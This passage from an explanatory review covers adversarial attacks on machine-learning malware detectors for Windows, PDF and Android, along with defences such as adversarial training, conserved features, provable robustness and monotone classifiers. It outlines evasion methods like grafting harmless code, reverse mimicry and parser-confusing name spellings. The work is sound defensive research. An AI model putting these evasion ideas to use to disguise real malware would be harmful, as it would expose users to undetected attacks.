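| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 77.4% | 87.1% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
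| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

Adding random imports made almost no difference, so longer lists alone don't explain the evasion. Even crudely copying common imports got about half of the malware past the detector when 50 were added. The network's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports. Of the malware that evaded detection with 20 imports added, 99% was placed in the harmless category the attack targeted.

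A detector that uses only imports is easier to fool than a commercial product that also uses other evidence. Dautartas and colleagues therefore added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3.

It isn't clear how much of that drop came from the imports. To add them, the researchers had to rebuild part of each file, and some engines look for exact patterns of bytes that any rebuilding might disturb. The researchers report no comparison with files rebuilt in the same way around random imports, which would have separated the two effects. The laboratory experiment is therefore better evidence that harmless imports can offset signs of malware. The VirusTotal test does show that simple changes to a file can fool many commercial scanners,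 though on average 22 engines still flagged each altered file, so a user with one of those engines would have been protected.

### Training attacker and detector in turn

Slawinski and Fu had recommended training on altered malware. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, tested whether one round of such training is enough. Their detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, using a standard set of static features. They attacked it with an existing tool that adds harmless content to a file or changes its structure while trying to keep the program working. The tool learns from the detector's outputs which changes evade detection.

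In the repeated version of the training, the tool first altered malware from the training set until the files evaded the detector. The defender then retrained the detector on the original data plus all the altered files that had evaded detection, and the tool attacked the new detector. This continued until the tool could find few or no new ways to evade it.

As in adversarial training for images, each attack targeted the latest version of the detector. But here the tool could make large changes to a file, as long as the program still worked.

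Jurečková and colleagues ran the experiment separately on three malware families. The table shows the share of malware that evaded each detector and, in brackets, the average number of queries the tool needed to succeed.

| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% (16) | 6.3% (932) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% (31) | 45.3% (80) | 1.9% (3,118) |
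| DCRat | 96.0% (16) | 90.0% (60) | 0% |

One round worked well for Mokes but hardly at all for DCRat. Jurečková and colleagues suggest that a single batch of altered files covers only a few of the possible ways to evade the detector, so the tool can still find others. The tool produced 155 successful files against DCRat detectors in each of three rounds and then none. The improvement didn't reduce ordinary accuracy, which ended between 98% and 100% for all three families.

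The tool ran new attacks against the final detectors, which makes this a better test than those of the retrained spam filters and age check, but it was small. Each family had only 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples in total, and the percentages are consistent with about 50 malicious test files per family. If so, the 1.9% for Strab represents a single file, and the average of 3,118 queries comes from one success. Even if none of 50 attempts evaded detection, the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

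The detectors were also trained and tested against the same tool. They had learned to withstand the changes this tool could make, and an attacker with a different tool might do better. Separating one malware family from harmless software is also easier than the task of an antivirus product, which has to recognise thousands of families at once.

### Detectors that are updated every month

Malware also changes for reasons other than evading a particular model. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a detector designed to keep up with such changes. In the 2024 data they used, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before. Each month for five months, they retrained the detector on older programs and 500 labelled new ones, then tested it on the following month's malware.

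The detector turned each program file into a picture and classified it with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs. This allowed a comparison of two different kinds of attack. The first came from image research and changed every pixel slightly, by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels in the weaker version. It was a white-box attack that altered only the picture, so the result did not have to match a working program. The second inserted detours and instructions that do nothing into real programs, and used only the detector's scores.

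Li and colleagues then retrained the detector against each attack. The table shows four of the nine versions they tested, with results averaged over the five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Adversarial training | Success of image-style attack | Success of attack on real programs | Unaltered malware caught | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
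| On altered pictures | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| On altered new programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| On altered new and old programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Each kind of training helped only against its own attack. Training on altered pictures prepared the network for faint changes to every pixel. A detour in a program leaves most of the picture unchanged but can turn a dark pixel bright, a much larger change than that training covered. Training on a few large changes, in turn, did not prepare the network for thousands of faint ones. Training on altered pictures also gave little protection against stronger image-style attacks. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on the change to each pixel from 2 to 8 brightness levels, the attack's success against the detector trained this way rose from 3.2% to 75.9%.

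Training on altered versions of the older programs as well as the new ones was essential against the image-style attack, cutting its success from 28.6% to 3.2%, because faint changes that fool the network on one picture tend to work on others. But changes to real programs are specific to each program, so altering the older malware did little to help the detector catch the new malware. It also replaced ordinary examples in the training data with unusual ones, and Li and colleagues say this is why the share of unaltered malware caught fell from 70.3% to 31.3%. This version took 76.8 times as long to train as the undefended detector.

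The 100% success rate of the image-style attack overstates the practical danger. The pictures are made from the program's bytes, so an attacker who changed nearly all of those bytes would damage the program's instructions. The 12.9% success rate is more realistic but depends heavily on the detector. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against an older network that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues think the ImageNet training made their detector less sensitive to small local changes. They also counted only malware that all nine versions had caught before the attack. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out borderline files that might have been easier to disguise.

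Altering only the new programs worked better against the realistic attack than the other defences did. It cut the attack's success rate by more than half and barely reduced detection, but training took about three times as long. Li and colleagues suggest running this detector alongside one trained on altered pictures and raising an alarm if either flags a file. They haven't tested the combination, which would raise the false alarms of both detectors.

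## PDF malware and the features an attack cannot do without

After the Cylance bypass, BlackBerry removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Researchers working on malicious PDFs had already tried the opposite approach of looking for the few features that attackers can't change without breaking their attack. A PDF can contain small JavaScript programs as well as text and pictures, and criminals use these scripts to exploit flaws in the software that opens the file.

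### How a PDF is built

The body of a PDF is a collection of objects, such as numbers, pieces of text, images and dictionaries. A dictionary pairs names with values, and a value can be a reference to another object. A PDF reader starts at a root object, which refers to a list of pages, and each page refers to its fonts and images. The root can also refer to an "open action", which the reader performs when the user opens the file, such as jumping to a page or running a script.

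The names from the root to an object form a structural path. For example, /Pages/Count leads to the number of pages. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presented a detector that uses these paths, which later researchers call SL2013. It records whether a file contains each of 6,087 common paths, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. It classifies files with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates malicious training files from harmless ones. SL2013 never examines the scripts, yet it caught 99.88% of malicious files in one test.

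SL2013 misses anything stored at a path outside its list. Šrndić and Laskov (2016) tried to reduce this blind spot in *Hidost* by merging paths that mean the same thing, such as paths to fonts that differ only in the name the file's author gave the font. Their detector, Hidost, also uses far fewer features than SL2013, with 961 in the version that other researchers later attacked.

PDFrate, a third detector, relies on a file's content and on metadata such as its author and creation date. Its 202 features include the file's size, the number of fonts and how often certain keywords occur. It finds them mostly by searching the file's raw text for patterns. Only 135 of the features are public, so researchers usually attack a copy of PDFrate built from those.

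Šrndić and Laskov expected SL2013 to be hard to evade. They assumed that attackers could only add content, since removing parts of a malicious file might break it. They tested the detector with what they called "the strongest conceivable mimicry attack", copying all the features of the file it considered most clearly harmless into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious files. The number it missed rose only from 28 to 30. They had no mathematical explanation for this result.

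### Searching for a disguise by trial and error

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, dropped the assumption that attackers can only add content. Their program, EvadeML, makes many copies of a malicious PDF and changes each at random by deleting an object, inserting one from a harmless PDF or replacing one with another. It opens every copy in a sandbox, an isolated test computer with a vulnerable PDF reader, and checks whether the copy still contacts the same internet addresses as the original. EvadeML discards the copies that no longer work, keeps those that the detector scores as most harmless, and repeats the process on them until the detector classifies a working copy as harmless.

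This is a black-box attack in problem space, so every success is a real file that still does harm.

EvadeML got all 500 malicious files in the experiment past each of two classifiers, PDFrate and SL2013 (which Xu and colleagues call Hidost). On one desktop computer, this took about six days for PDFrate and two for SL2013. Many of the versions that evaded SL2013 differed from the originals only in having added content, an approach Šrndić and Laskov had thought would hardly ever work.

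The figures for SL2013 are too high because a programming error made EvadeML compute some of the detector's features wrongly. In a later experiment with the error fixed, SL2013 resisted 16% of attacks. Xu and colleagues also drew the 500 files from a pool of 10,980, most of which they had to leave out because the files didn't show their malicious behaviour in the sandbox. Each of the 500 exploits one of two flaws in Adobe's reader, reported in 2007 and 2009.

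### Signs of a careless attacker

Xu and colleagues examined which features had changed in one case where inserting ordinary pages lowered a malicious file's PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The font count, which rose from 0 to 70, had by far the largest effect. Most malicious PDFs in the training data had no fonts because their creators hadn't included any text, but the attack works just as well with fonts.

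A missing author name is a similar clue. Ordinary office software usually fills in the author field, while someone assembling a malicious file by hand often leaves it blank. The omission predicts malware well only because attackers have had no reason to add a name, and they can add one in seconds once a detector penalises the omission. An attack needs very little of what a normal document contains, so many of the differences found in training are things the attacker left out.

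Commercial scanners had the same problem. In the talk *Classifiers Under Attack*, Evans (2016) reported that 179 of 380 malicious PDFs got past Gmail's scanner after small additions that only made the files different and longer. He concluded that "classifiers cannot rely on superficial features".

### Training on simulated and real attacks

Adversarial training against EvadeML is slow because every altered copy has to run in a sandbox. It would be much faster to simulate the attack in feature space, by directly editing the numbers that represent each file. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether training on these simulations protects a detector against real attacks.

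Let m be the feature list of a malicious file and f(x) the detector's score for a list x, with higher scores meaning more malicious. The simulated attacker looks for the x that minimises

f(x) + λ·Σ (x_i − m_i)².

The first term rewards lists that look harmless, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises changes. For yes-or-no features, the sum is the number of features changed. The formula does not check whether a working PDF with those features could exist.

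For comparison, Tong and colleagues also trained each detector on EvadeML itself. They ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, retrained the detector, and repeated this for about ten rounds or until EvadeML could no longer evade the detector. They then tested each detector against EvadeML on 100 malicious files not used in training. The table shows the share of those files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

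| Detector | No adversarial training | Trained on simulated attacks | Trained on EvadeML | Simulated attacks, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFrate, original features | 2% | 100% | 96% | Not tested |
| PDFrate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | Not needed | 100% |

Training on simulated attacks helped SL2013 and Hidost, but about a third of the real attacks still succeeded. This training also made both detectors worse at catching unaltered malware when they were set to give very few false alarms. Training on EvadeML attacks worked much better and hardly affected ordinary accuracy.

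Evans had reported much worse preliminary results with Hidost. One retrained version let through 49% of attacks and flagged 77% of harmless files, while another flagged no harmless files but let through every attack. The difference may partly come from the type of model, since Evans used a random forest and Tong and colleagues used a support vector machine. The number of retraining rounds also matters. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, SL2013 was easy to evade for the first few rounds and began to resist evasion only after about six.

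### Why PDFrate behaved differently

PDFrate's features are hard to change one at a time. Inserting a page changes the number of objects, the number of fonts, the file's size and several averages at once. The simulated attacker can change each of these independently, which gives it more freedom than a real attacker has. This probably explains why a version of PDFrate trained to withstand the simulation also withstood EvadeML.

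In SL2013 and Hidost, each feature records whether a particular kind of object is present, so a real attacker can add or remove many features almost individually. The simulated attacker can also remove the features of the malicious script. The resulting example has the features of a harmless document but goes into the training data labelled "malicious". The detector learns little about real attacks from such examples and may flag harmless files as a result.

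Tong and colleagues also made a version of PDFrate that recorded only whether each of its numbers was zero. To their surprise, it resisted every EvadeML attack without adversarial training and remained very accurate on ordinary files. They don't explain why, but the example with the inserted pages suggests a reason. The number of pages in that file rose from 1 to 68 and the number of objects from 11 to 230. Neither change would affect the yes-or-no version, because both numbers were already above zero. Adding 70 fonts would have no more effect than adding one. An attacker can therefore no longer lower the score by adding more harmless content of a kind the file already has.

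### Finding what the attack needs

A conserved feature is one that can't change on its own without breaking the malicious function. To find such features, Tong and colleagues deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and opened the remaining file in a sandbox each time. If the file still misbehaved, the deleted object's feature wasn't conserved. They then replaced each of the remaining candidates with an object from a harmless file and tested again, since an attack may need some object at a certain path, but not necessarily the original one.

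A feature that one malicious file needs may be unnecessary in another. Tong and colleagues therefore combined results from many files and dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. This left 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the version of PDFrate that uses yes-or-no features. Four of SL2013's eight features directly involve JavaScript. The others include the open action, which can start the script, and the list of pages.

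Harmless PDFs have pages too, so a conserved feature may be useless for telling malicious PDFs from harmless ones. This is why ordinary statistical methods don't reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to select the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved. The method had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved features.

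A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack but was too inaccurate to be practical. When it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless files, it still missed 11% of unaltered malware. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features in the detector and made the simulated attacks more realistic by preventing the attacker from changing the conserved ones. The simulated attacker still minimised the same formula.

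This raised SL2013's resistance from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%, without running EvadeML during training. It also recovered some of the accuracy lost in ordinary simulated training. The choice of features to hold fixed matters, but its effect is unpredictable. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, SL2013's resistance rose to 100%, but Hidost's was 53%, lower than with no fixed features.

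### Attacks the detector hadn't trained on

The detectors trained on EvadeML had also been tested on it, so Tong and colleagues tried other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, uses a neural network to add harmless features to malware until a detector accepts it. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML caught none of MalGAN's output, while those trained with fixed conserved features caught all of it.

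EvadeML stops once a version passes, so its examples are probably disguised only just enough to work. MalGAN can add many more harmless features. The simulated attacker tries to look as harmless as possible, which prepares a detector for heavier disguises. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in Windows malware detectors, where each kind of adversarial training helped only against the attack used in that training.

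The MalGAN test is limited because MalGAN produced feature lists rather than working PDFs. MalGAN also only adds features, so it leaves the conserved ones in place, which matches the assumption made in training.

A reverse mimicry attack inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF, so almost everything else in the file is genuine. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Tong and colleagues used 376 such files, which also got past most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. The files evaded some detectors that used only conserved features as well, because the scripts were at paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't check.

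### Working but unreadable

A script at an unlisted path still runs, but the detector records the feature as absent. An attacker can also hide a feature by changing how the file is written. PDF allows more than one spelling of the same name, and PDF readers accept them all, but a program that searches the raw text for one spelling misses the others.

Tong and colleagues used this principle to attack the copy of PDFrate. A detector that used only the four conserved features caught none of the altered files, even though the scripts in those files still worked. The version trained on simulated attacks with those features fixed caught 98%, presumably because it had learned to use other evidence. So the conserved features were more useful as a constraint during training than as a detector's only features.

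An attacker can change the features a detector extracts from a file without changing what the file does, so whether a feature is conserved depends on the extraction software as well as on the attack. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov argued that file processing had become "the weakest link of malware defense" because detectors and real applications parse the same file differently.

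Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Extract Me If You Can*, measured how often common extraction tools miss scripts in PDFs. They modified Adobe Reader to record every script it was about to run, then compared these records with the output of several tools on more than 160,000 files. Each tool missed scripts in hundreds of files. By combining several of the tricks they found in those files, they got a malicious PDF past every detector they tested.

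The remedy is to read files the way the victim's software does. Carmony and colleagues raised an existing detector's detection rate from 68% to 96% by connecting it to their modified Adobe Reader. But a modified reader matches the behaviour of only one version of Adobe Reader, and adapting the method to another version takes a few hours of manual work. A defender whose users have many versions would need many modified readers.

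### Detectors with a proof

Every result so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead trained neural networks that provably withstand certain kinds of change. They divided a PDF into the 42 branches that can start at its root, such as the pages, the metadata and the open action. One guarantee is that inserting anything into any single branch can't make a malicious file pass as harmless. Another covers deleting anything from a single branch.

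The pages branch alone has 1,195 yes-or-no features, which allow 2^1,195 combinations, far too many to test. Chen and colleagues calculated limits on the score instead. Suppose a file's score is 4 − 1.5a − b, the threshold is 1, and the attacker can set a and b to anything from 0 to 1. The lowest possible score is 4 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the detector flags the file whatever the attacker chooses. For a neural network, the method calculates the range of possible values at each layer in turn. The calculated range can be wider than the true one, so the method may fail to prove that the detector will always flag a file, even when it will.

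During training, Chen and colleagues added the worst loss within these limits to the ordinary loss. The table gives the share of malicious test files for which they proved that no change of the stated kind would evade the detector.

| Training | False positives | Deletions in one branch | Insertions in one branch | Insertions in all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 0% |
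| Adversarial, one branch | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Provable, one branch | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Provable, one branch and all insertions | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

The adversarially trained network caught 84.6% of malicious files when Chen and colleagues attacked it with insertions in one branch, but it had no guarantee against insertions, and a stronger attack might have got more files through. The guarantees came with more false alarms. The last network wrongly flags 1.89% of harmless files, about 27 times the ordinary network's rate, which would be a serious problem for a mail service that scans millions of documents. A monotone detector, whose malware score can never fall when features are added, had about as many false positives as the last network, but its guarantee against deletions in one branch covered fewer than 9% of files.

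An attacker can also make changes that the guarantees don't cover. Chen and colleagues ran an improved version of EvadeML against the network with guarantees for one branch. By changing several branches, the attack eventually evaded detection with every file, but it had to change up to 475 features, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. The network in the last row still resisted 44% of attacks after three weeks of an adaptive attack. It also caught 50.8% of files made by reverse mimicry, while the network with guarantees for one branch caught none. The guarantees apply to changes in malicious files, and reverse mimicry starts from a harmless file.

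*CARE* (2022) adds logical rules to this kind of detector, for example that a malicious PDF must have an open action. These rules resemble conserved features, but the researchers picked the features by hand, based on how common they were in malicious and harmless files. One rule expects a length entry that, according to Chen and colleagues, many PDF readers don't need, so an attacker could remove it without breaking the script.

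*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that Tong and Chen and their colleagues improved the training but kept features that were too shallow. It reports a false positive rate of 4.96% for Tong and colleagues' method. The paper's own detector translates each object in a PDF into a short description, uses a language model to turn that description into numbers, and analyses the network of references between objects. It also has its own extraction software, which repairs malformed files before reading them.

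On the main dataset, the detector wrongly flagged 0.07% of harmless files and resisted every attack in the strongest test that used working PDFs. This result covers only the attacks tested, unlike Chen and colleagues' guarantees. Accuracy fell from 99.93% on the main dataset to 96.62% on a larger one, so the low error rate may not hold for the more varied files scanned in practice.

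## Android malware detectors whose score cannot be lowered by additions

Adding harmless text to malware got it past Cylance's antivirus product, and inserting pages into malicious PDFs got them past PDF detectors. A monotone detector prevents such attacks because additions can never lower its malware score. Much of the recent research on monotone detectors concerns Android apps, which researchers usually describe as a plain set of features.

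### How an app becomes a set of features

An Android app is a compressed archive with three main parts. The manifest declares the app's components and the permissions it needs, such as permission to send text messages. The code contains strings, such as web addresses, and the app's instructions, including calls to Android's own functions. The resources include images and screen layouts.

DREBIN, a detector from 2014, represents an app as an unordered set of features, each a short line of text recording a permission, component, function call or web address found in the app. Many later detectors use the same features. In the 224,965 apps that Herzog and colleagues studied, the median app had 199 features and the most any app had was 36,265.

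Most detectors then keep a fixed list of features, often 10,000, chosen from the training data. They record a 1 for each feature the app has and a 0 for each it lacks. DREBIN adds up the weights of the features marked 1, much like the invented ransomware detector that subtracted points for harmless strings.

### Grafting harmless code into malware

To lower such a score, an attacker has to add features to a real app without breaking it. Pierazzi and colleagues did this by grafting, which means inserting code from a harmless "donor" app into malware. Their program looks for the desired feature in the donor and cuts out that code, along with the functions it calls and the instructions that prepare its inputs, so that the piece is complete.

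The program then puts the grafted code behind a condition that is never true when the app runs. The malware should therefore behave as before, but a static detector still counts the new features. The condition is hard to recognise as false, so software that strips out unused code leaves the grafted code in place.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the attack on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded DREBIN and also Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Making a disguised app took a few minutes on average.

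Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) doubt in *DroidBreaker* that many of these disguised apps would work. A graft can bring in large amounts of unneeded code, and the altered app often can't be rebuilt. Earlier researchers mostly checked that an app installed and started, but malware often does its damage in the background, so an app can start normally with its harmful part broken. Reported success rates for grafting are therefore probably too high, especially when they count changes to a list of features instead of working apps.

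### Removing the negative weights

The simplest way to make a linear detector monotone is to remove its negative weights. The invented detector gave 3 points for encrypting the user's files and 2 for hiding the program's window, subtracted 1 for each familiar harmless string, and flagged any program that scored 2 or more. The table shows the effect of ignoring the strings. It includes a harmless backup program that encrypts files for privacy, shows its window and contains two of the strings.

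| Program | Original score | Alarm? | Score without negative weights | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 5 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Ransomware with four harmless strings | 1 | No | 5 | Yes |
| Backup program | 1 | No | 3 | Yes |

The four strings no longer help the ransomware, but the detector now flags the backup program. Although the strings were easy to fake, they had been good evidence that a program was benign.

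Raising the threshold to 4 would clear the backup program and still catch this ransomware, but it would also let through any ransomware that shows its window, since that scores 3 too. The detector's remaining features can't distinguish such ransomware from the backup program. Doing so would require another sign of harm that the backup program lacks, such as a demand for payment.

### When a detector is safe from every allowed change

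Gimenez and colleagues developed a general theory of such detectors. Given a set M of changes that an attacker can make, they write P ≤ P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. If M contains only additions, the plain ransomware comes before the version with four strings, but not the other way round. Two unrelated programs may have no order.

A detector is robust if, whenever it flags P and P ≤ P′, it also flags P′. Two conditions are enough to guarantee this. The first is that the features are monotone, so no change in M can lower any of them. The second is that the classifier is monotone, so its score can't fall if none of its features do. With φ(P) for the features of P and f for the score, the proof is a single chain:

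P ≤ P′ ⟹ φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) ⟹ f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)).

If P reaches the threshold, so does P′. This holds however many changes the attacker makes.

Additions can still lower a monotone classifier's score if they lower the features it uses. Many Windows detectors record what share of a file's text each character makes up, and adding text made of other characters lowers that share. When Gimenez and colleagues trained a monotone neural network on a standard set of features that included such shares, 71.5% of malware samples withstood all eight attacks they tried, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

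### The converse and its limits

Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier with suitable features. A simple version of the argument uses the robust detector's output as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. Because the detector is robust, no change in M can turn a 1 into a 0, so this feature is monotone. A classifier that flags every program whose feature is 1 is also monotone and gives the same output as the original detector.

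Their own proof uses the detector's score instead of its verdict. This requires a slightly stronger assumption than their definition provides, because under that definition a robust detector's score can fall as long as it stays above the threshold.

The proof shows that if an accurate robust detector is possible, an equally accurate monotone one is possible with the right features, so designers lose nothing by considering only monotone detectors. It doesn't help them find those features, because it builds them from a robust detector that already exists. When a monotone detector performs badly, the features may be poor, or there may be no accurate robust detector for that set of changes.

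Sometimes a designer can combine features that an attacker can lower into a monotone one. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Let a be the number of calls to CreateFile and b the number of calls to CreateFileEx. Each swap lowers a by 1 and raises b by 1, so a isn't monotone. A combined feature u·a + v·b changes by v − u with each swap, and by u − v if the attacker swaps back. For the feature to be monotone, neither change can be negative, so u must equal v. The simplest such feature is a + b, the total number of calls to the two functions. Swaps don't change this total, and additions can only raise it.

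Their detector, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacked files and passes them to a monotone network. The table compares it with other neural networks on Windows malware. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Network | Features | AUC | Malware that withstood all attacks |
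|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard, several thousand | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone | Standard, several thousand | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotone | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| ERDALT | Learned combinations of the standard ones | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The hand-picked features, such as the number of sections in a file, are hard for an attacker to reduce without the source code. They made the network robust but much less accurate. ERDALT lost no accuracy compared with the ordinary network, but its robustness is not guaranteed in practice, because the proof assumes that training covers every effect an attacker's changes can have on the features, and ERDALT learned from only 1,033 attacked files.

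### The price of ignoring harmless evidence

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues had already built a monotone detector for Windows programs. For each of 13 categories of features, they asked in which direction an attacker could easily change the features. They dropped five categories, including the internet addresses a program contacts, because attackers could change them in either direction or because they didn't fit a monotone model. This left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

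Incer and colleagues had to rewrite some of the remaining features. An attacker can remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't add one, so the researchers recorded a 1 when the signature was missing. They also merged loading a function at startup and loading it while the program runs into one feature, because attackers can easily switch between the two. Counting calls to either of two equivalent functions makes swaps useless in the same way.

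Incer and colleagues trained the detector on older antivirus scans and tested it on the next 40,000, repeating this for five dates between 2013 and 2014. On average, an ordinary detector using all the features caught 74.6% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% with a false positive rate of 1.0%. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It reflects both the monotone constraint and the removal of half the features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

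Whether the lower detection rate is worth accepting depends on how many attackers disguise their malware. Suppose a share q of malware uses an additive attack that always beats the ordinary detector. The ordinary detector then catches 74.6·(1 − q)% of all malware, which drops below the resistant detector's 61.9% once q exceeds about 17%. Below that share, the ordinary detector catches more. But attackers have more reason to disguise their malware if the detector is easy to evade.

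A defender can also run both detectors and raise an alarm if either one flags a program. Incer and colleagues made each detector a little stricter about what it flagged to keep false alarms down. Together, the two caught about 73% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.1%, nearly matching the ordinary detector's accuracy. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and attackers could not hide those programs with the changes that the researchers considered easy. Additive attacks could still hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary detector caught.

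Microsoft, citing this work, notes that attackers routinely add clean features to malware, and that evading a monotone model would require removing malicious ones. The constraint also works on logs of a program's activity as it runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new log line can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless-looking activity can't offset earlier harmful activity.

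### Why sums let harmless evidence cancel harmful evidence

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a monotone detector for Android, to lose less accuracy. They started from DeepDrebin, a simple neural network that uses DREBIN's features. Its first layer gives each feature s a list of 200 numbers, φ(s), and adds up the lists for all the features in the app's set S:

r_j = Σ φ_j(s), for j = 1 to 200, summed over every s in S.

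The rest of the network turns these 200 totals into a score. If one total works like the invented detector's original score, adding four harmless strings lowers it from 5 to 1. The app still has its harmful features, but the total no longer shows them clearly.

Herzog and colleagues saw this happen in DeepDrebin. Before the attack, 28% of the internal values that tended to raise the malware score were active in an average piece of malware. Harmless grafts reduced that share to 13%.

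### Taking the maximum instead

MalSets replaces the sum with the maximum:

r_j(S) = max φ_j(s), over every s in S.

In the example, the largest contribution is the 3 from encryption, and adding any number of strings worth −1 each leaves it at 3. In general, if an attacker adds a set of features o, each value becomes the larger of r_j(S) and r_j(o), so it can rise but never fall. This holds because the network processes each feature separately, so the added features can't change the numbers for the old ones.

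But the final layer can still undo this protection. Suppose the network also has a second value that measures harmless evidence, and each harmless string sets it to 1. The final layer computes

score = harmful value − 2 × harmless value.

The plain ransomware scores 3 − 0 = 3 and triggers an alarm at a threshold of 2. Adding a single harmless string raises the second value from 0 to 2 without lowering the first, so the score drops to 3 − 2 = 1 and the ransomware gets through.

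Herzog and colleagues found the same weakness in their detector before they constrained its final layer. Under attack, the values that counted towards a malware classification didn't fall, but the share of active values that counted against one rose from 63% to 71%. This was enough for the white-box attack to evade the detector almost every time.

MalSets therefore uses a final layer with no negative weights:

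score = w_1·r_1 + … + w_200·r_200 + b, with every w_j ≥ 0.

Since grafts can't lower any r_j, they can't lower the score. The layer before the maximum needs no such constraint, so the network can learn what each feature contributes.

Summing the contributions instead of taking their maximum also gives this guarantee, as long as none of them are negative. However, many weak signs can then add up to as much as one strong sign, which makes harmless apps with many features look suspicious. Herzog and colleagues also tested this version and found it equally secure but slightly less accurate.

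### Features that appear after training

MalSets also works without a fixed list of features. New apps introduce new component names and web addresses, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period did not appear in the training year. A detector with a list of 10,000 features used only about 27% of a typical app's features in the test period.

MalSets instead gives each feature's text to a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, which turns it into 3,072 numbers. Features with similar text tend to get similar numbers, so the detector can use names it has never seen.

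This matters more for monotone detectors than for ordinary ones. If a harmless app has every feature that a piece of malware has, a monotone detector must give the app at least as high a score, as it did with the backup program. With the fixed list of 10,000 features, Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware. The share fell to 14% with a list of 100,000 and to 3% with all the features, because most malware then had at least one feature that set it apart.

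### Thirty months of attacks

Herzog and colleagues tested the detectors on apps that appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. They counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it, which was true of about 10%. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, adjusted its settings using those from the first half of 2022, and tested it on those from the remaining 30 months. Every month, they also trained each detector on 400 new, correctly labeled apps, generally those it had classified with the least confidence.

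Five attackers could each add up to 100 grafts per app from a collection of 33,280. Two picked grafts at random, and one of these two knew which features the detector used. A third, EvadeDroid, tried random grafts and kept only those that lowered the score. A fourth, AdvDroidZero, used the scores to guide its search. The fifth, the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, always chose the graft that lowered the score most.

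The table gives each detector's F1 without attack and the share of detected malware that then evaded it in the white-box attack. F1 combines the share p of alarms that are correct with the share r of malware caught:

F1 = 2·p·r / (p + r).

| How the detector combines features | Weights that must not be negative | F1 | Evaded white-box detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, fixed list (DeepDrebin) | None | 37.5 | 100% |
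| Sum, fixed list | Last layer | 17.5 | 100% |
| Sum, fixed list | All layers | 13.1 | 0% |
| Maximum, fixed list | None | 45.7 | 99.5% |
| Maximum, all features | None | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Maximum, all features (MalSets) | Last layer | 38.4 | 0% |
| Sum, all features, no negative contributions | Last layer | 36.3 | 0% |
| Decision trees, fixed list, after Incer and colleagues | All features may only raise the score | 23.9 | 0% |

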